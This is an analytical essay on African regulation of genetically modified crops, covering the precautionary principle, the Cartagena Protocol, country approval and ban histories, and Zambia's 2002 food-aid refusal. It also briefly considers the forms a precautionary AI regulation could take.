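# What African regulation of genetically modified crops implies for precautionary AI regulation

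## What are GM crops, and what does it mean to regulate them with precaution?

A genetically modified (GM) crop is one whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually by inserting a gene from another species. Farmers in the United States, Argentina and Canada began planting GM crops widely in the mid-1990s, but most of the world did not follow. Since the late 1990s, African governments have banned, delayed and approved these crops, and in some cases banned them again. Much of the argument has been about whether a state should restrict a technology as a precaution, before anyone has shown that it does harm. The same governments now face that question about artificial intelligence (AI), which, like most GM seed, comes largely from foreign companies.

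### Two traits, and the harms regulators look for

Breeders have altered plants for thousands of years by selection and by crossing, which reshuffles all the genes of both parents. Genetic modification (GM), a laboratory technique that dates from 1973, moves a single chosen gene and can carry it between species that cannot interbreed. Companies brought the first GM farm crops to market in 1995 and 1996. By 2000, according to Paarlberg's *The Politics of Precaution* (2001), the United States had 69 per cent of the world's GM crop area, Argentina 23 per cent and Canada 7 per cent.

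Most of those early crops had one of two traits. A Bt crop carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes the plant poisonous to certain insects, mainly caterpillars, so the farmer can spray less insecticide. A herbicide-tolerant crop survives a weedkiller, most often glyphosate, that would otherwise kill it. The farmer can spray the whole field after the crop has come up, kill only the weeds, and plough less. Paarlberg, a political scientist, estimated that American soybean growers saved roughly US$6 an acre, even though the seed was more expensive and yields did not change. They used more glyphosate, but their use of more toxic and longer-lasting weedkillers fell by a larger amount. Companies chose these traits for customers who could pay, and as of 2001 they had not invested in GM versions of cassava, millet or cowpea.

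Regulators' first concern is whether the food is safe. Animal feeding trials, a standard test for pesticides, work poorly for anything as complex as a whole food, so assessors compare the GM plant with a nearly identical conventional line that has a history of safe use. As *The precautionary principle* (Jansen van Rijssen, Morris and Eloff, 2015) describes, laboratories measure nutrients, toxicants and other compounds in both plants. The trials span several environments and include ordinary commercial varieties to show how much the crop varies without genetic modification. Assessors then examine the intended change and any significant unintended difference. Allergies are a difficult part of the assessment. The inserted gene may produce a protein to which some people react, or the modification may raise the level of an allergen the plant already made. Regulators had paid little serious attention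 to the second possibility until shortly before 2015.

Other harms arise in the field. Pollen can carry the inserted gene to a neighbour's crop or a wild relative, which biologists call gene flow. This could produce hardier weeds or leave the neighbour unable to sell a harvest as GM-free. Insects can also evolve resistance, because if every plant in a field is poisonous to them, only the tolerant ones survive to breed. A small trial may not reveal either problem, since both depend on how widely and for how long farmers grow the crop.

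Another worry, which laboratory tests cannot assess, is that farmers will depend on seed suppliers. Companies add a technology fee to the price of GM seed, and some contracts forbid farmers to replant harvested grain or sell it as seed. This is a real change for farmers who save seed from one season to the next. But growers of conventional hybrid maize also depend on suppliers. They buy new seed each year because the hybrid's advantages are lost when its grain is replanted.

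### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is the idea that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against a threat of serious or irreversible harm. Governments adopted its weak form in 1992 at the United Nations summit on environment and development. They agreed, in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, that states facing such a threat should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for postponing cost-effective protection of the environment.

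The strong form is usually called Wingspread, after a 1998 conference of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares the conference's statement with Rio's. Unlike Rio's, the Wingspread statement does not require the damage to be serious or irreversible, and it does not mention cost. It also makes whoever proposes an activity responsible for proving it safe, so the public does not have to prove it dangerous.

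The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong form of the principle and considers the weak form a truism. No sensible government waits for certainty before it acts, so a principle that merely forbids such waiting adds little, though Sunstein grants that it is useful against lobbies that demand unambiguous proof of harm. The strong form forbids everything, because every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Approving a Bt crop, for example, risks gene flow and resistant insects, but refusing it leaves farmers spraying insecticide or losing part of the harvest, which also puts health and livelihoods at risk. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, summarizes the critics' charge as a dilemma in which the principle is either vacuous or irrational.

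Defenders of the principle have replied to both halves of the dilemma. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel answers the charge of emptiness by arguing that even the weak form rules out decision methods that can't proceed without numbers, such as cost-benefit analysis when nobody can supply the probabilities. Officials also haven't always followed the supposed truism. They ignored early warnings about asbestos because they lacked proof, and by the time the proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The paralysis objection assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal, and defenders deny both assumptions. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argues that putting the burden on firms gives them a clear reason to research the dangers of their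 own products.

Sachs's argument is persuasive where the developer holds most of the data, as a seed company does. But Sunstein makes an important point in passing, that everything depends on what the party with the burden of proof must show. Requiring good data on named risks is ordinary licensing, but requiring proof that a crop will never cause harm amounts to a ban, because no finite set of trials could prove that.

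Sunstein borrows four versions of the precautionary principle from another lawyer, Richard Stewart, and they are more useful than a split between weak and strong. The first and mildest says that uncertainty does not bar regulation. The second keeps an activity some margin below the level at which harm has appeared. The third requires the best available technology unless the activity's supporters can show that the activity poses no appreciable risk. The fourth and strictest prohibits the activity unless they can show the same. The versions differ as much in the tool they use as in their degree of caution, and a government can be very cautious about a risk while choosing a mild tool, such as a label.

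### The Cartagena Protocol

In January 2000, governments adopted the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000), which turned precaution into a trade procedure for GM organisms. It came into force in 2003. The treaty covers "living modified organisms", which include seed and whole grain capable of sprouting but not flour milled from them. Its central procedure, advance informed agreement, requires that the importing state receive notice and make a decision before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment.

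Suppose a company wants to export Bt maize seed to another member country for planting. The exporting country's government notifies the importing country's authority in writing, or requires the company to do so. The notice identifies the organism that supplied the gene, the method of modification and the intended use. It also includes an existing risk assessment, the seed's legal status in the exporting country and the reasons for any ban there. The importing country has ninety days to acknowledge the notice and say whether it will proceed under its own law or the Protocol's default procedure.

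Next comes a risk assessment, which must be scientifically sound and done case by case. Assessors identify any new characteristic of the plant that could harm biological diversity or human health, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and advise whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. They judge these risks against those of the unmodified plant in the same environment. The importing state is responsible for the assessment, but it may require the exporter to carry it out and the notifier to pay for it.

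Within 270 days of receiving the notice, the importing state must approve the shipment (with or without conditions), prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline by a defined period. Time spent waiting for that information does not count toward the 270 days. Failure to respond within 90 or 270 days does not count as consent, so an authority that lacks the staff to answer has in practice refused the shipment.

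Under Article 10.6, the Protocol's clause on uncertainty, incomplete knowledge of how far an organism might do harm "shall not prevent" the importing state from taking a decision, as appropriate, to avoid or minimise that harm. The clause permits a refusal but never requires one, and no provision requires an exporter to prove that a crop is safe. Sunstein therefore seems to overstate the case when he reads the Protocol as a strong version of the precautionary principle. The clause is still wider than Principle 15, which it is supposed to apply, because it does not mention serious or irreversible damage, or cost-effective measures. An annex to the Protocol adds that assessors should not necessarily take missing knowledge as a sign of risk, or of its absence.

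Article 26 lets governments weigh socio-economic considerations, but only those arising from the organism's impact on biological diversity, with special regard to the value of that diversity to indigenous and local communities. A government could consider the loss of traditional maize varieties, but not the price of seed on its own. The decision must also respect the state's other international obligations.

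Grain for eating or milling goes through a less demanding procedure, in which the importing state decides under its domestic rules. A developing country without such rules may announce that it will assess the risk and decide within 270 days. If it doesn't communicate a decision in that time, it is not taken to have consented or refused.

### When a provisional ban must come up for review

By contrast, the World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)* (1994) allows members to restrict trade to protect human, animal or plant life or health, but they must base the restriction on a risk assessment and may not keep it without sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.7 makes an exception when the evidence is insufficient, allowing a member to act provisionally on the information it has. The member must then seek the missing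 information and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

The Protocol contains no such duty. An importing state may reopen a decision whenever new science appears, and an exporter with new evidence may request a review and expect a reasoned answer within ninety days. But nobody has to look for new evidence, and a refusal can stand indefinitely if nobody asks for a review. Under the SPS Agreement, the government that imposed the restriction must seek the missing information and review the measure. This gives a provisional ban something close to an exit condition, meaning a finding, date or procedure that ends it. The condition is loose, because the agreement sets no fixed deadline and Lang (2008) notes that the consequences of failing to seek the information or carry out the review are not entirely clear.

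The Protocol leaves largely unclear which treaty prevails for states that belong to both. Its preamble states that it does not change existing treaty obligations, but also that it is not subordinate to other treaties. When the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a WTO case against Europe's halt on GM approvals, the panel declined to use the Protocol to interpret trade law, because not every WTO member had joined it.

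Negotiators also postponed the question of who pays if a GM crop does damage. Article 27 only starts a process for writing liability rules, with a target of four years. One possible rule is strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. A farmer whose crop had picked up a modified gene would have to prove the damage and its source, but not that the seed company had been careless. The African Union's Model Law, a template for national biosafety statutes, adopted strict liability. This can work as a precaution even without a ban, because a company that cannot estimate how much it might owe may stay out of the market.

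### From the laboratory to the seed shop

A GM crop needs other permissions besides the one for import. Domestic law governs these, and most countries require them in much the same order. Scientists first test a Bt maize in a laboratory and then in a closed greenhouse, to check that the inserted gene works and passes to the next generation.

The next stage is a confined field trial, a small outdoor test under measures to stop the crop from spreading. In the American system that Paarlberg describes, the developer applies to the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, part of the Department of Agriculture. The application lists the new genes and their origin, the purpose of the test, and the precautions against the escape of pollen or plant parts. A reviewer considers the effects on endangered species and on other species the crop is not meant to harm. For crops the agency already knows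 well, the developer can file a shorter notification instead.

The developer must apply again for commercial release, which lets farmers grow the crop without confinement. It submits the trial results and data on environmental effects, and the agency publishes the application for public comment. The agency approves the application if the plant poses no significant risk to other plants and is as safe to use as traditional varieties. The Environmental Protection Agency must also approve Bt plants because they make their own pesticide, and it may set growing rules to slow the evolution of resistant insects.

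Even then, the seed may not be on sale. Most countries with a formal seed law also require variety registration, for which officials test whether a variety is distinct and uniform and whether it performs well enough to be worth selling. This requirement also applies to conventional seed and has little to do with biosafety, but it can delay sales by seasons. A permit at one stage gives no right to a permit at the next, so a government can allow field trials for years without ever letting farmers plant the crop.

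The United States regulates GM crops through existing agencies and laws, and judges each product by its intended use. European governments wrote separate laws that apply whenever the laboratory technique of genetic modification is used. European regulators still approved about 18 GM products between 1992 and 1998. New approvals stopped in 1998, after a scandal unrelated to GM crops. British officials had told the public for a decade that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" was safe to eat, but in 1996 it became clear that the beef could kill people. After that, few people believed European health authorities when they continued to say that GM food was safe.

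### Paarlberg's scale

Paarlberg proposed a scale of four postures to compare governments that faced this divide. A promotional policy speeds the spread of GM crops, a permissive one is neutral, a precautionary one slows it without a complete ban, and a preventive one blocks it. Each government gets a separate score in five areas: intellectual property, biosafety, trade, food safety and consumer choice, and public research investment. Biosafety and trade matter most for the African record.

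| Posture | Biosafety | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | Token screening, or acceptance of other countries' approvals | Little or no control on imports of GM seed |
| Permissive | Case-by-case screening for demonstrated risks | Science-based controls, no tighter than for non-GM seed |
| Precautionary | Case-by-case screening for demonstrated risks and for scientific uncertainties | Separate and tighter controls, with labels on imported GM food |
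| Preventive | No careful screening; officials presume risk because the crop is GM | A block on all GM imports |

Policies in the other areas range between similar extremes. A state can protect an inventor's rights over a new seed or deny them, treat GM food like any other food or require it to be kept fully separate in the market, and pay for its own GM research or prohibit it.

A policy is permissive on this scale if it holds GM and conventional crops to the same standard, even a high one. The separate scores are also useful because governments are often inconsistent. Brazil and India both spent public money on GM crop research while their biosafety policies held back planting. Of the four countries Paarlberg studied (Brazil, China, India and Kenya), only China had approved commercial planting by mid-2001.

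Paarlberg's scale sorts policies by whether they speed or slow a technology, but it doesn't show whether slowing it was wise. The boundaries between its categories can also blur, since Paarlberg concedes that precautionary import rules can become so burdensome that they amount to prevention. And it classifies the policies a government chooses, which an understaffed agency may be unable to carry out. Other writers have drawn the lines differently. Moitui's 2011 Cape Town doctoral thesis, *Implementation of the Precautionary Approach in the Regulation of Genetically Modified Organisms*, groups Kenya with South Africa and Namibia among the permissive regimes, though ten years earlier Paarlberg had counted Kenya among the countries slowing GM crops.

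### What a precautionary rule for AI can be

A precautionary rule for AI would likewise restrict a system, or a use of one, before anyone had shown harm. It might require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), much as a biosafety authority must approve the commercial release of a GM crop. It might ban a particular use by any system, such as scoring citizens for trustworthiness. A government could instead pause the building or deployment of a class of systems, in which case the conditions for lifting the pause would matter a great deal. Or it could pass a risk-tiered law like the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses, imposes duties such as testing and record-keeping on high-risk ones, and leaves the rest largely unrestricted. Prior approval puts the burden of proof on the developer at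 every release, while a tiered law does so only for the uses that legislators have listed.

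## Which African countries banned GM crops, which approved them, and when did they change course?

By June 2026, ten of Africa's 54 countries had approved a GM crop for farmers to grow, according to ISAAA's *Africa-based Biotech and Biosafety Information Portal Launched* (2026). They are South Africa, Sudan, Malawi, Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Eswatini, Ghana, Burkina Faso and Rwanda. The six approved crops are cassava, cotton, cowpea, maize, potato and soybean. African farmers were growing about 3.98 million hectares of GM crops, close to 2 per cent of the world's GM area.

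The International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-biotech Applications (ISAAA, 2026) describes itself as a non-profit that advances knowledge of biotechnology by "supporting transformative technologies", so it promotes the crops it counts. Anyone can check its list of approvals against government decisions, but its hectare figures are estimates and deserve more caution.

### Approval is not planting

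*Regulatory provisions for post-release monitoring of genetically modified organisms in Africa* (Njagi, Muriuki and colleagues, 2026) found only eight countries that had commercialised GM crops. ISAAA's count also includes Burkina Faso and Rwanda. Burkina Faso has a new approval for Bt cotton from 2024 to 2033, but its farmers were not growing the crop commercially. The Kigali newspaper *The New Times* reported on the day ISAAA published its count that Rwanda's GM cassava, potato and maize were still moving towards release (republished by allAfrica as *Rwanda Nears Release of First Biotech Crops*, 2026).

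Most of Africa's GM crop area is in South Africa. Esterhuizen (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, estimated that South African farmers planted 3.4 million hectares with GM seed in the 2024/25 season, roughly 85 per cent of ISAAA's total for the continent. About 2.3 million of those hectares were maize, 1.1 million soybean and 16,000 cotton.

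The share is approximate because the two figures come from different sources. Njagi and colleagues put South Africa's GM area at 2.74 million hectares. ISAAA AfriCenter's booklet *10 Top Facts About Agricultural Biotechnology and Biosafety* gave South Africa 2.69 million of the continent's 2.93 million hectares in 2023, or 92 per cent. But the booklet's numbers appear to be carried forward from earlier years, since *Genetically modified organisms*, a review of national rules, gives the same continental total, 2.9 million hectares, for 2019. The apparent rise to almost 4 million may therefore reflect changes in counting as much as new planting.

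Sudan is a distant second in GM crop area. Its Bt cotton spread from 20,000 hectares in 2012 to 240,000 in 2018, about 95 per cent of the country's cotton land, according to *Genetically modified crops in Africa* (Ipinyomi, Aliyu and colleagues, 2026), a review of nine countries. The same review puts Nigeria's GM area at 10,000 hectares.

### The record by country

The table draws mainly on the reviews by Njagi and colleagues and by Ipinyomi and colleagues. A dash marks a date that neither review gives.

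| Country | Biosafety law | First field trial | First approval for growing | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1997, in force 1999 | 1989 | Bt cotton, 1997 | No reversal |
| Egypt | Draft only, since 2006 | Before 2008 | Bt maize, 2008 | Growing suspended, 2012 |
| Burkina Faso | Current law 2012 | — | Bt cotton, 2008 | Suspended 2016; new approval for 2024–2033 |
| Sudan | 2010 | — | Bt cotton, 2012 | No reversal |
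| Malawi | 2002 | Before 2016 | Bt cotton, 2016 | Ban on unmilled GM imports from 2002 |
| Eswatini | 2012 | 2016 | Bt cotton, 2018 | No reversal |
| Ethiopia | 2009, relaxed 2015 | About 2016 | Bt cotton, 2018 | Maize approved, 2025 |
| Nigeria | 2015 | — | Bt cotton, 2018 | Cowpea 2019, maize 2024 |
| Kenya | 2009 | By 2004 | Bt cotton, 2019 or 2020 | Import ban 2012–2022; appeal court later suspended imports |
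| Ghana | 2011 | Before 2022 | Bt cowpea, 2022 | Seed reached farmers, 2024 |
| Rwanda | 2024 | By 2024 | On ISAAA's list by 2026 | No release by June 2026 |
| Mozambique | Decree of 2007, replaced 2014 | 2017 | None | None |
| Uganda | None | 2007 | None | Refused trials sought in 2000 |
| Tanzania | Regulations, eased 2015 | — | None | Minister opposed to GM crops |
| Zimbabwe | 2006 | — | None | Gene-editing guidelines, 2026 |
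| Zambia | 2007 | None on public record | None | None |

South Africa was the first African country to approve GM crops, in 1997. Burkina Faso, Egypt and Sudan followed between 2008 and 2012, but two of those three later stopped growing them. Six more countries gave their first approvals between 2016 and 2022.

Eight countries began with cotton, Egypt with maize, and Ghana with cowpea. Governments may have found it easier to start with a crop grown mainly for fibre, because food safety objections have less force there. Ethiopia explicitly took this approach in its 2015 amendment, which at first let researchers work only on non-food GM crops.

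Biosafety laws have been a poor predictor of when countries approve GM crops or whether they use them. The first approval came two years after the law in Sudan, three in Nigeria, eleven in Ghana and fourteen in Malawi. Njagi and colleagues list Zambia, Mali, Senegal, Niger, Benin, Namibia and Côte d'Ivoire as having laws but not using the technology.

Some of the dates conflict, often because writers mean different things by approval. Malawi's regulators cleared Bt cotton for release into the environment in 2016. According to *Commercial Release of Genetically Modified Crops in Africa*, four hybrids then went through performance trials at five sites in 2017 and 2018, and a seed committee registered them in 2019. Njagi and colleagues date Malawi's approval to 2018. They date Ethiopia's cotton approval to 2019, while Ipinyomi and colleagues date it to 2018. Both reviews date Kenya's cotton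 approval to 2020, but *Biosafety regulatory frameworks in Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Sweden* dates it to 2019. Sources also differ on when Kenya began planting. Human Progress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops*, quoting ISAAA, lists Kenya as a new grower in 2024, but ISAAA AfriCenter had already listed it for 2023. Intervals of a year or two in the table are therefore not very reliable.

### South Africa: GM crops before the law took effect

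South African scientists began field trials of GM crops in 1989, according to *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*. The country had no GM law then. SAGENE, a scientific committee the government had set up in 1979, advised on safety. Officials issued the trial permits under regulations attached to the Agricultural Pests Act of 1983, according to *The regulatory management of GMOs in South Africa* (Jaftha, 2012). Jaftha chaired the council that later took over these decisions.

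South Africa's parliament passed the GMO Act in 1997, the same year regulators approved Bt cotton. But the Act did not take effect until 1 December 1999, as the government's *Genetically Modified Organisms Act 15 of 1997* (1997) records, and by then Bt maize was also on the market. The campaign group GMWatch emphasises this gap in *How they fixed South Africa*, complaining that the government elected in 1994 had no expertise in the field and left regulation to SAGENE. The early permits did have a legal basis in the pest regulations. Still, farmers were already growing two GM crops when the Act's new decision-makers started work, and nobody had to decide under the new law whether the country should admit the technology.

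South Africa's *Genetically Modified Organisms Act, 1997* is meant both to "promote the responsible development" of GM organisms and to limit harm to the environment. Esterhuizen describes how applications are decided. A Registrar checks that an application conforms to the Act. Ten scientists on an Advisory Council then evaluate the risk assessment and send a recommendation to the Executive Council, which includes seven government departments, among them agriculture, health, environment and labour. The application fails unless all seven agree. Amendments that took effect in 2010 added socio-economic considerations and brought the Act into line with the Cartagena Protocol.

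Since 1997 South African regulators have approved 34 "events" for growing. An event is a particular insertion of new DNA, or a combination of such insertions, from which breeders can derive many varieties. All 34 are in maize, soybean or cotton, and all came from four multinationals, Bayer, Corteva, Syngenta and BASF. GM seed is now planted on more than 80 per cent of the maize area, about 95 per cent of the soybean area and virtually all of the cotton area. After insects became resistant to the first Bt maize, seed companies replaced it with a newer type in 2010.

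South Africa adopted GM crops early, but its rules are not lax. Regulators require a separate approval when a company combines two traits they have already approved, and they allow no trace of unapproved GM material in imported grain. In 2023 the government confirmed that gene-edited crops, in which scientists alter the plant's own DNA at chosen points, must go through the same assessment as GM crops even if they contain no foreign DNA. Opponents have also used the courts. *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts* describes how Monsanto applied in 2014 to release a drought-tolerant maize, and how the African Center for Biodiversity's objection the next year began nine years of litigation. On Paarlberg's scale, South African biosafety policy would fall between permissive and precautionary.

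### Nigeria: the regulator came first

Nigeria's parliament created the National Biosafety Management Agency through a 2015 Act, before any farmer could legally grow a GM crop. The agency approved Bt cotton in 2018, and the crop was fully on the market by 2020.

In 2019 Nigeria became the first country to release Bt cowpea, a bean that resists the pod borer, a caterpillar that eats its pods. Ahmadu Bello University's Institute for Agricultural Research developed the variety with Australian government scientists and the African Agricultural Technology Foundation, a non-profit based in Nairobi. The US Agency for International Development and the Rockefeller Foundation were also partners. Because public and non-profit bodies did the work, the crop is a counterexample to the view that GM seed is a foreign corporate project, although the national programme still depended heavily on foreign institutions.

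The agency took longer to approve maize. It cleared TELA maize, which combines insect resistance with drought tolerance, for environmental release and field trials in 2021, and approved four varieties for farmers in January 2024. A backlash in parliament followed. Ipinyomi and colleagues report that opponents suspect a hidden agenda behind GM crops and a Western takeover of the seed sector, and have lobbied for laws to restrict growing or imports. The backlash had not undone the approvals by June 2026, when Nigeria was still on ISAAA's list.

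Approval in Nigeria is also temporary at first. A permit lasts ten years, and the holder must report on monitoring every year. The holder may continue releasing the crop without a new permit only after 20 years without evidence of risk. In July 2026 the agency announced that it had destroyed 57 cartons, or about 950 kilograms, of unapproved GM cotton seed, as allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported. The agency called the case a breach of the rules rather than a safety incident.

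### Countries with a reputation for bans

Several countries reported to have banned GM crops have policies less definite than a ban. Daily News' *GMO rift widens* quotes Tanzania's agriculture minister, Hussein Bashe, as saying that the country "is not open" to the technology, though the newspaper misdates the end of Kenya's ban by two years, so its details need care. Tanzania's written rules are milder than the minister's position. In 2015 the government replaced strict liability for GM damage with fault-based liability, and it has allowed confined trials of GM maize and cassava. The country therefore has a legal route to approval, but its government is unwilling to use it. A new minister could reverse that stance more quickly than parliament could repeal a statute.

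Zimbabwe set up a biotechnology authority under a 2006 Act and has run Bt cotton trials, but it has released no GM crop to farmers. In August 2026 the authority issued guidelines that exempt some gene-edited crops from GM rules once the developer confirms that no foreign DNA remains, according to ISAAA's *Plant Innovation Updates* (2026). Zimbabwe is now more permissive than South Africa on gene editing.

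Zimbabwe also consumes GM crops that it does not grow. It bought about 1.28 million tonnes of South African maize in the year to April 2025, after a drought. Much of that maize was probably GM, given how much of South Africa's crop is. South African law requires exporters of GM grain to show that the importing country has authorised it, so any GM shipments needed Zimbabwe's consent.

Algeria and Madagascar are not on ISAAA's list of countries that have approved a GM crop for growing. Their absence alone does not show that they ban GM crops, because a country can also be missing from the list if it has no working regulator or if no company has applied.

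### What set off the changes

The codes below show the reason that officials or reviewers gave for each change or, if they gave none, an event that came shortly before it. The possible codes were drought, pest, new regulator, court, change of president and market loss.

| Change | Code | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya bans GM imports, 2012 | None of the six: a health alarm | Biosafety law only three years old |
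| Egypt suspends Bt maize, 2012 | Change of president, loosely | No biosafety law; fear for exports to Europe; distrust of Monsanto |
| Ethiopia relaxes its law, 2015 | None clear | Demand for domestic research |
| Burkina Faso suspends Bt cotton, 2016 | Market loss | Farmers were satisfied with the crop |
| Nigeria approves cotton and cowpea, 2018–2019 | New regulator | Foreign partners already behind the cowpea |
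| Kenya lifts its ban, 2022 | Drought and change of president | Both in the same year |
| Ghana approves cowpea, 2022, and distributes seed, 2024 | New regulator, then court | Eleven years between law and approval |
| Nigeria and Ethiopia approve maize, 2024 and 2025 | Pest | Development began years earlier |
| South Africa clears US maize and soybean imports, 2024 | Drought | Requests from traders; US government help |
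| Burkina Faso approves Bt cotton again, 2024 | None clear | New hybrids |
| Kenya's appeal court suspends GM imports | Court | Farmers' and campaign groups' lawsuit |

A new regulator is the most common explanation for approvals, but it is closer to a precondition than a cause. Uganda, which has no biosafety law, has run more than 17 field experiments but released no GM crops. Countries that have biosafety laws but haven't used them show that a legal framework alone doesn't lead to approvals.

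Drought has mostly led governments to relax their rules on importing GM crops, rather than on growing them. In 2024 it cut South Africa's maize harvest by 22 per cent and its soybean harvest by 33 per cent. That autumn the government cleared the remaining American GM events, first for soybeans and then for maize. Esterhuizen adds that most governments in southern Africa allow GM grain during severe shortages if they cannot find other grain. It makes sense that a food emergency would change import rules first, because a shipment of food arrives within weeks, while a new crop needs years of trials. Kenya went further in 2022, when its government opened the way to growing GM maize as well as importing it.

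Court decisions have both helped and hindered GM crops. In May 2024 a Ghanaian court dismissed a nine-year-old lawsuit against GM products, and farmers received Bt cowpea seed the same year. In Kenya, judges have dismissed petitions against GM crops, but the Court of Appeal has suspended government action on GM imports until it holds a full hearing.

The evidence that pests led countries to approve TELA maize is weaker than the timing suggests. The maize resists the fall armyworm, a caterpillar that reached Africa in 2016 and spread quickly, but it came out of Water Efficient Maize for Africa, a project that began in 2008. The armyworm may have made approval more urgent, but it was not the reason the maize was developed.

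Burkina Faso's reasons for withdrawing are the clearest. The cotton companies that bought the whole crop found that Bt varieties gave shorter fibres, which sold for less. They decided to phase the varieties out, although farmers liked the yields, and gave their own losses as the reason. Egypt's reasons are the least clear, because Ipinyomi and colleagues give at least five for its suspension and nothing in the record shows which of them would have been enough.

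Eleven changes spread over six codes can't support a general theory. There is one clear case of market loss and one of a court order that blocked imports. Kenya had a drought and a new president at the same time, so one case can't separate their effects. The cases also influenced one another. Other governments considered Burkina Faso's withdrawal when deliberating about GM crops, and ISAAA AfriCenter reports that data from Nigeria supported an approval of Bt cowpea in Burkina Faso. Nigeria and Ethiopia approved maize from the same project, so their decisions are closer to one piece of evidence than two. When societies copy each other, counting each as a separate test exaggerates the evidence, which anthropologists call Galton's problem.

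A list of changes also omits the droughts, elections and pest outbreaks that did not change policy. In Kenya in 2026, for example, drought had ruined the harvest, and the country needed to import about two million tonnes of maize, half its annual requirement. Yet in September, the columnist Wandile Sihlobo was still urging the government to let GM maize in, in allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026).

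## Did export markets and food aid decide the early bans?

Many supporters of GM crops believe that African governments kept the crops out for fear of losing European customers, who had rejected GM food. Thomson, a molecular biologist at the University of Cape Town, takes this view in *Why is Africa reluctant to use GMO crops?*, and Paarlberg defended it at length in a 2008 book, *Starved for Science*. In *Case Studies of African Agricultural Biotechnology Regulation*, Godfrey (2013) gives trade as only one reason for the early caution. Governments also doubted that the crops were safe for people and biodiversity, and distrusted the seed companies' patent claims. Zambia is the best-known test of the trade explanation, because in 2002 it refused American maize while millions of its people were short of food.

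### What the United States offered

In the 2001/02 season, bad weather cut the combined cereal harvest of Lesotho, Malawi, Mozambique, Swaziland (now Eswatini), Zambia and Zimbabwe by 29 per cent. GAO's *Foreign Assistance* (2003), an inquiry by the investigative arm of the US Congress, concluded that this decline alone would not have caused a food crisis. Malawi had sold its entire grain reserve, and land seizures in Zimbabwe had cut commercial maize production by three-quarters. Poverty and HIV/AIDS had left many households with few resources to cope. Estimates of the number of people at risk rose from 12.8 million in May 2002 to 15.3 million in January 2003, about a quarter of the six countries' population.

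The United States, the largest donor, sent about 280,000 tonnes of whole maize and smaller amounts of maize meal and other foods. American grain handlers usually mixed GM and conventional maize, so any shipment might contain both. Several governments therefore asked for milled maize, which farmers could not plant, so that GM genes would not spread to local fields.

American officials would not agree to send only milled maize. They estimated that milling it in the United States would double the cost of the aid, and they worried that doing so would suggest unmilled maize was unsafe. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN agency in charge of the relief effort, shared the cost of milling in Africa with national governments and other donors. Milling there could add as much as US$80 a tonne, and it cut the maize's shelf life from twelve months to three.

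The table lists the terms each government accepted alongside estimates of need from *Feeding the famine?* (Zerbe 2004). The terms come from Zerbe and GAO, whose accounts differ slightly on Lesotho and Malawi.

| Country | People affected | Terms for American maize |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 6.7 million | Milled only, under strict handling rules |
| Malawi | 3.5 million | Milled by preference, but whole grain accepted in practice |
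| Zambia | 2.9 million | None accepted, even milled |
| Lesotho | 650,000 | Asked for milling, but did not insist |
| Mozambique | 650,000 | Milled |
| Swaziland | 250,000 | No objection |

Bad advice from the UN added to the confusion. The head of its Food and Agriculture Organization wrote that the Cartagena Protocol, which was not yet in force, recommended milling GM food aid and subjecting it to advance informed agreement. The Protocol recommended neither for grain meant as food. The organisation issued a correction after the United States complained, but its representatives in Malawi and Zimbabwe then repeated the error.

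### Why Zambia refused even milled maize

GAO reports that WFP and American officials told Zambia in February and March 2002 that the donated maize would probably include GM varieties. According to *The real story behind the food crisis in Zambia*, an account on the campaign site GMWatch, WFP disclosed this only once the maize was in the country. The Zambian government probably knew by June, when its vice-president said it would gladly take the maize that Zimbabwe had refused because nobody could certify it as GM-free.

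A public debate then began, strongly backed by the main opposition party. On 16 August, after a six-hour public meeting, the government suspended all imports and distribution of GM food. President Levy Mwanawasa called the maize "poison", the Mail & Guardian reported, but agreed to send scientists abroad to study it.

The head of USAID, the American government's aid agency, invited seven Zambian scientists to the United States, which they visited in September before going on to South Africa and several European countries. In their report, they concluded that GM maize carried a high risk of eroding local varieties and that its safety as food remained unsettled. They also warned that planting it might harm exports of baby corn, honey and organic food to Europe. The government confirmed its refusal on 29 October. The report may not have influenced the decision much. Mantell reported for the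 science news site SciDev.Net that Mwanawasa had already told the head of WFP that an interim version supported refusal and that the final one would probably do the same.

GAO asked seven biotechnology experts to review the Zambian report. On health, two called it fair and accurate, two disagreed and three did not answer. On the environment, three called it fair and accurate and two disagreed. The experts generally expected GM maize to cross with local maize, but disagreed about whether this justified a ban. Four suggested milling the maize as a way to feed people safely.

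Milled maize cannot be planted, so milling removes the risk to local varieties and, with it, most of the risk to exports. A government worried only about European customers could have accepted milled maize, as Zimbabwe and Mozambique did. Zambia refused even milled maize, so concern about exports alone does not explain its decision. Mwanawasa publicly cited health, saying that Zambians should not be "guinea pigs".

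Zerbe suspects that farm politics mattered at least as much. By the time the region had settled on milling the grain, forecasts pointed to a Zambian maize surplus in the next harvest, and farmers feared that late American shipments would depress prices. The refusal also attracted more European aid, which made it easier to sustain. Export lobbying may still have played a part. *GM-free private standards and their effects on biosafety decision-making in developing countries* (Gruère and Sengupta, 2009) cites several sources that attribute the refusal to companies selling organic vegetables to Europe. A supermarket might object to any association with GM food, even if the maize had been milled and could not grow.

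### What the refusal did to hunger

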